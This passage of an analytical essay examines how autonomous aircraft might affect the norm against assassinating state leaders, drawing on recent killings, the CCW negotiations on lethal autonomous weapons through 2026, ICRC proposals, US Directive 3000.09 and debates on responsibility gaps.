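He argues that the norm originally rested on two broader sets of values. Under liberal values, assassination was wrong because it was a treacherous and barbaric way to kill. State sovereignty protected certain victims because they represented a state. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of war from 1863, condemned assassination without mentioning sovereignty. During the Cold War, governments increasingly treated assassination as an offence against sovereignty alone. When a US Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had been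 involved in plots against foreign leaders, other states complained about American interference but said little about assassination itself.

Großklaus's most detailed example is Israel's killing of Khalil al-Wazir, a senior Palestinian leader, at his home in Tunis in 1988. The UN Security Council condemned the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The resolution mentioned assassination in its preamble, although Großklaus writes that it didn't, but it condemned the raid as aggression against Tunisia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Western delegates likewise spoke of sovereignty and avoided the word "assassination". Großklaus concludes that the norm against assassination had already lost its liberal support. Sovereignty was meanwhile losing ground to human rights, so governments could later justify targeted killing in the name of liberal values.

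The history is persuasive, but the same example suggests that Britain and France later weakened their position even on sovereignty, the part of the norm that Großklaus thinks survived the Cold War. In 1988 both voted, as permanent members of the Security Council, to condemn a killing on a third state's territory. When the United States killed Soleimani in Iraq in 2020, they issued a joint statement with Germany that didn't mention his death.

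Großklaus's account challenges Haas and Fischer's forecast less than its title, "Friction, not Erosion", implies, because a new weapon would more easily damage a norm that had been losing support for decades. They disagree mainly about how much technology matters. Großklaus thinks scholars have overstated how much drones explain changes in norms, as opposed to changes in practice. If he is right, autonomous aircraft could lead to more killings without making them much more acceptable.

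Ian Hurd, the political scientist who wrote the special issue's closing article, thinks rules and practice constantly remake each other, because governments use rules to explain their actions and their explanations change what the rules mean. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, draws on Hurd's argument that the Charter in effect encourages states to go to war "under the banner of self-defence". On this view, Article 51 could become more prominent even as it restrains states less, so how often governments invoke it would be a poor measure of its strength.

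### What governments said about recent killings

A better test is how governments justify a killing and how others respond. A government that is reinterpreting a norm claims that the killing fits an exception and offers facts that others can dispute. It still condemns killings that don't fit. If the norm is eroding, governments stop claiming exceptions, and others stop objecting even when the justification is poor. A killing that the old rules already allowed is weak evidence either way. For example, legal scholars have not objected to Ukraine's targeting of Russian generals, but the generals were commanders in an ongoing war.

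The United States at first justified killing Soleimani by reinterpreting the rules on using force. In its letter to the Security Council, it invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter and cited an "escalating series of armed attacks in recent months" by Iran and militias Iran backed. One official compared the strike to the shooting down of Admiral Yamamoto.

*Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* finds the legal argument weak. An Iraqi militia, Kata'ib Hizballah, had fired the rockets that killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019, and the United States offered no evidence that Iran had ordered the attack. American aircraft had already struck the militia in response, five days before Soleimani died. Still, the argument rested on factual claims that critics could check. The administration later relied more on the claim that Soleimani had "American blood on his hands", which is about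 what he deserved.

The evidence that the rules are eroding is stronger in Khamenei's case. Duroy and Trenta point out that neither the United States nor Israel had directly killed a sitting head of state before. When American forces earlier attacked places where Muammar Gaddafi or Saddam Hussein might be, officials took care to say that any death would have been incidental. In 2026 the American and Israeli governments celebrated killing Khamenei and emphasised his record, but offered no credible legal basis. After Israel killed Ali Larijani, who had led Iran in practice for about two weeks after Khamenei's death, Israel's defence minister promised to "repeatedly lop off the head of the octopus" (quoted in Aspects of History's *Has 2026 Changed the World of Assassination?*).

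Duroy and Trenta worry that such moral claims are harder to contest than legal ones. A lawyer can show that no attack was imminent, but it is much harder to refute the claim that a man was so wicked that killing him was justified.

In a comment on their article, a reader objected that Khamenei died in an armed conflict, so the peacetime ban did not apply. The objection has some force, because he was also commander-in-chief of Iran's armed forces. Even if the war was illegal, the law on conduct within it still applied. Another reader replied that any assassination would then be legal if the attacker bombed enough other things at the same time. Both points seem right, so the anti-assassination norm does little to protect a leader once another state is willing to start a war.

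Some scholars had expected the norm to keep protecting state leaders. Tannenwald (2008), in *Targeted Killings*, judged it "reasonably robust at the top". *Membership has its privileges*, from 2022, argued that the society of states acts as a "firewall", which had confined targeted killing to violent non-state groups outside that society. Soleimani's death was already hard to reconcile with this view, and Khamenei's is harder still. The firewall might survive in a weaker form if attackers first describe a state as an outlaw. The United States listed the Revolutionary Guards as terrorists before it killed their general, and Israel's defence minister called Iran's government a "regime of terror". Most governments might then remain safe, but a powerful enemy could remove a government's protection by calling its state an outlaw.

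The case that the rules have eroded is therefore strong for the United States and Israel and weaker for the rest of the world. Duroy and Trenta, writing two days after Khamenei's death, expected other states' reactions to be decisive. They also note that many states still denounce assassination when they see themselves as the victims. Israel's willingness to kill officials was also not entirely new. Al Majalla's *Assassinations and international relations after the US-Iran War* reports that from the 1950s Israel targeted Egyptian and Jordanian military leaders whom it linked to raids by Palestinian militants.

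### What later scholars took from the article

Few later scholars seem to have examined Haas and Fischer's argument closely. Großklaus, their fellow contributor, discusses it most fully, using the article to show that modern targeting doctrine is older than the war on terror. He also notes their expectation that targeted killing will spread to other kinds of conflict, but doesn't test it. A bibliography from the Graduate Institute in Geneva (2021) only lists the article, alongside other works that include many legal studies of autonomous weapons. AI governance researchers appear to have rarely cited it.

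Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, cite the article only in a footnote, alongside other works, but their theory suggests how autonomous weapons could change norms without anyone defending a killing in public. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern practical standards such as efficiency. Militaries and engineers create procedural norms as they design, test and use weapons, mostly out of public view. These norms can then change what people think the fundamental norms require.

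Suppose an air force builds an aircraft to find and kill one general. Its engineers must decide how closely a face or a vehicle has to match before the aircraft attacks, and how long it may keep searching after losing contact with its commanders. If the aircraft performs well in trials, other programmes may copy these settings. Years later, when diplomats discuss how much human control the law should require, militaries might already treat the settings as normal.

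Bode later applied a related argument to targeted killing. She distinguishes the legal order from a wider normative order, which includes what governments have come to see as normal or appropriate. Drone strikes justified by a broad reading of self-defence have not created new customary law, because states have neither followed the practice uniformly nor consistently said that the law permits it. But the strikes can still make such uses of force seem normal, so governments could become used to killings that Article 2(4) was meant to prevent, even if its text stays the same.

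This partly answers the difficulty about secrecy, since hidden practices can also shape what militaries consider normal. It works better for norms on how to use a weapon than for the norm against killing foreign leaders, because engineers can settle how reliably an aircraft must identify its target, but a government has to decide to kill a leader.

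## Whether treaties, central control or accountability could prevent it

Haas and Fischer expected little from international regulation and thought that senior authorities' control over individual strikes would help only partly. Diplomacy since 2017 has borne out their view of regulation. Their view of central control is harder to assess, because such control restrains officers more than it restrains the leaders who give them orders.

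### How the CCW makes rules

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in its five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

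The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The advantage is that any rule they adopt has the consent of the states that build the weapons. But a member can also use the consensus rule to obstruct procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so the delegates met informally.

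The treaty's record is mixed, as Sauer (2016) recounts in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. Its members banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. Their protocol on landmines was too weak for many governments, which agreed a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997. CCW talks on cluster munitions failed in 2011, three years after other states had concluded a separate treaty. Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither outside treaty.

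### Ten years of talks

In December 2016, after three years of informal meetings, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. The UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017. Haas and Fischer made their forecast when formal talks had barely begun.

The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the next review conference, in December 2021. Two years later the members gave the group the more definite task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

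Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 that belonged to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Diplomats discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental". The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Austria was less pleased, saying that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.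 Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, then had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the final night in Geneva. He writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at around two in the morning the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members have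 until 2028 to work on a possible accord.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents, and China, Iran and Israel among those that abstained. A year later the committee approved a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) notes that this resolution arranged talks in New York open to every state. The full assembly adopted a third on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). This resolution asked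 the members of the CCW, where a single state can block a decision, to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

### The case for a ban

Haas and Fischer cite an article by Sauer, a German political scientist, that argues for a ban on autonomous weapons. Sauer feared that such weapons on opposing sides could interact in untested ways and turn a crisis into a war within moments. He doubted that software could weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. He also wrote that letting an algorithm decide to kill a person arguably violates human dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

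Sauer argued for acting in 2016 because, as long as nobody had the weapons, no state would lose an advantage under a verifiable ban and all would avoid an arms race. He admitted that verification would be difficult. An aircraft may need only a software change to attack without human permission, so inspectors could learn little from examining it about how its owner would use it in a war.

Sauer foresaw four possible outcomes of the Geneva talks: a ban, restrictions short of a ban, a non-binding code of conduct, or nothing tangible. By December 2026 the result lay somewhere between the last two. He had been encouraged that no government was openly promoting autonomous weapons. That is no longer true, since Russia told the September meeting that it already saw "big advantages" in them.

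None of this refutes Sauer, who recommended a ban but did not predict one. His fallback was for like-minded states to agree on a ban outside the CCW, as they had with landmines. A growing taboo against letting machines decide to kill might then influence even governments that stayed out. Agreement outside the CCW is now the most likely route to a treaty, but it looks least promising for targeted killing between states, because the United States and Israel, which have carried out the most prominent such killings, would probably not join.

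### Would a ban on targeting people be enough?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed the rule that most directly addresses the practice Haas and Fischer describe. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile, the pattern a weapon searches for, represents a person. This would rule out an autonomous aircraft that searches for a general's face.

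An aircraft that hunts for the general's car might not be covered, because its target profile represents a vehicle rather than a person. A second ICRC proposal would close most of this gap by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian car is a military target only while the general is using it, and he may have lent it to his daughter by the time the aircraft arrives. But an attacker could still send the aircraft after an armoured command vehicle with the general inside.

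The draft that the expert group took into its final session in 2026 had no ban on targeting people and no longer included the limit to military objects that had been in earlier versions.

Even with both rules, a government could dispute whether they covered its aircraft. The working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If an officer has entered the general's name, the government can say that the officer selected the target and the aircraft merely found him. American policy already treats some weapons this way. A treaty meant to stop targeted killing would have to specify that choosing a person in advance doesn't count as selecting the target of the attack.

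The rule would also not cover other methods of targeted killing. Missiles from a piloted drone killed Soleimani, a hidden bomb killed Haniyeh, and missiles from crewed jets killed Khamenei. The ICRC's proposals would allow all three methods. A ban could keep autonomous aircraft from making such killings easier, which is the danger Haas and Fischer identify, but it could not reverse the spread that has already happened.

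### What central control can do

Haas and Fischer saw early signs that the White House's close involvement in drone strikes under President Obama was giving way to "a less centralized procedural approach" under President Trump. They cite a March 2017 Washington Post report that Trump's administration was looking for ways to make strikes easier to launch. Later that year Trump replaced Obama's rules with looser ones that no longer required high-level review of each strike.

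These changes concerned suspected terrorists, and a president is unlikely to leave the killing of a foreign leader to a regional commander. Trump himself authorised the attack on Soleimani, and the American and Israeli governments together chose the hour of the attack on Khamenei. Central control worked as intended in both cases, and the men died because those who held it wanted them dead. Central control can stop an officer from starting a war on his own initiative, but it does much less to stop a government whose policy is to kill leaders.

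Central control also weakens once an aircraft is out of contact. With a piloted drone, a president can approve the killing of a general in the morning and call off the attack in the evening. An autonomous aircraft that has lost its link can follow only the instructions it took off with. Even if the president approved all of them, including how many bystanders would rule out a strike, the president may be unable to respond to something nobody foresaw.

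Cruise missiles pose a similar problem, but usually for a shorter time and against a fixed target that people have already examined. The aircraft in Haas's 2014 essay might be unreachable for half a day while it searched for a mobile target.

Leaders who insist on control could refuse to use autonomous aircraft. That is probably the most central control can do to limit the practice, and it may matter a good deal in peacetime, when killing the wrong person could start a war. This restraint is less reliable during a war, because jamming can cut the link to a remotely controlled aircraft, which is the main reason to want an autonomous one. Requiring someone to sign off doesn't guarantee much thought either, as the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza suggest.

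### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and lightly revised in 2017 and 2023. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Sauer objected that this could let weapons operate without any human judgment if somebody decided that none was appropriate. He preferred "meaningful human control", a phrase from the British campaign group Article 36, under which a person must know enough about the target and the weapon to do more than press a button.

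In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) describes the directive as strict and says it was still the department's policy in January 2026. A proposal to develop an autonomous weapon goes through several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must also pass tests against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures.

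But the directive contains little about when a commander may use a weapon that has passed review. Senior officials would approve the type of aircraft, perhaps years before anyone chose a particular target. Their review offers some protection against defective aircraft, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone from deciding to use an approved aircraft to kill a foreign minister.

Deveraux wants the department to fill the gap with rules that require training and certification for operators, give commanders clear authority to launch, set separate restrictions for each mission, and require the military to investigate mistakes. He argues that people always control an autonomous weapon, because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. In his view, a trained staff that plans a lawful attack has exercised the required judgement before launch.

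This reasoning holds up reasonably well for a short attack on a warship at sea, but less well when the aircraft may search for a moving person for hours, because the facts behind the plan can change. Deveraux also warns against keeping the authority to launch at "unnecessarily high levels". He speaks only for himself, but if the Pentagon followed his advice, it would weaken the restraint in which Haas and Fischer place some hope. His mission restrictions could partly make up for this, for example by setting a time after which the aircraft must return.

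The text that the CCW experts agreed in September would not clearly forbid control by advance approval either. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said as the session closed that the text's references to human control and judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase. If other states read the text this way, militaries' own settings and habits could become the standard in practice, which is how Bode and Huelss expect procedural norms to form.

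### Who is responsible for the death

Even if no treaty or procedure prevents a government from carrying out a killing, people can still ask who should answer for it. Haas and Fischer cite two works that approach this question very differently, but they take no position on it in their abstract.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then causes harm, neither had enough control, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

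The legal scholar Gregory McNeal studied how American officials carried out targeted killings. *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014) follows the process from the making of kill lists to the strikes themselves, and examines how superiors, the law, professional standards and politics hold the many officials involved to account. Most of the decisions he describes come before the attack, so they would remain if an autonomous aircraft replaced the drone, but the crew would no longer take a last look at the target. Involving so many officials also makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible, since each can say that someone else approved the strike.

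In the case of targeted killing, a simple reply to Matthias is that whoever orders a named person's death is responsible for it. Matthias was concerned with harm that nobody chose, but a targeted killing begins with someone choosing a victim. How well this reply works depends on what happens after the order.

If the aircraft finds and kills the right general, the president who ordered the killing got what he intended. If the killing was illegal, he is as responsible as he would be had he sent a man with a rifle, whether or not he could have predicted the aircraft's route or explained how it recognised a face.

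Suppose the aircraft kills the general's brother, who looks like him and has borrowed his car. If tests had shown that the software confused relatives, those who used it anyway took a known risk with other people's lives. If a manufacturer hid the test results, much of the blame moves to the manufacturer. Matthias's gap appears only if everyone tested the aircraft carefully and it failed in a way none of them could have expected. Even then, one can blame the president for sending a weapon he knew to be unpredictable into a city. But risking a stranger's life is a lesser wrong than deciding to kill him, so part of the gap remains.

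Accountability can also fail when humans control the drone. In August 2021, American military personnel watched an aid worker's car in Kabul for hours and mistook him for a terrorist. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. Autonomy would make it harder to identify who made such a mistake, but identifying them has not always led to consequences.

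Finally, suppose the two governments agree a ceasefire while the aircraft is out of contact, and it kills the general that night. Matthias's argument doesn't apply, because the aircraft did what its users told it to do. They knew they might be unable to recall it, and they chose how long it could keep searching. A commander who set a two-hour limit during peace talks took reasonable care, but one who allowed twelve hours did not. The president is also responsible if he approved the longer limit, even though by nightfall he was trying to stop the attack.
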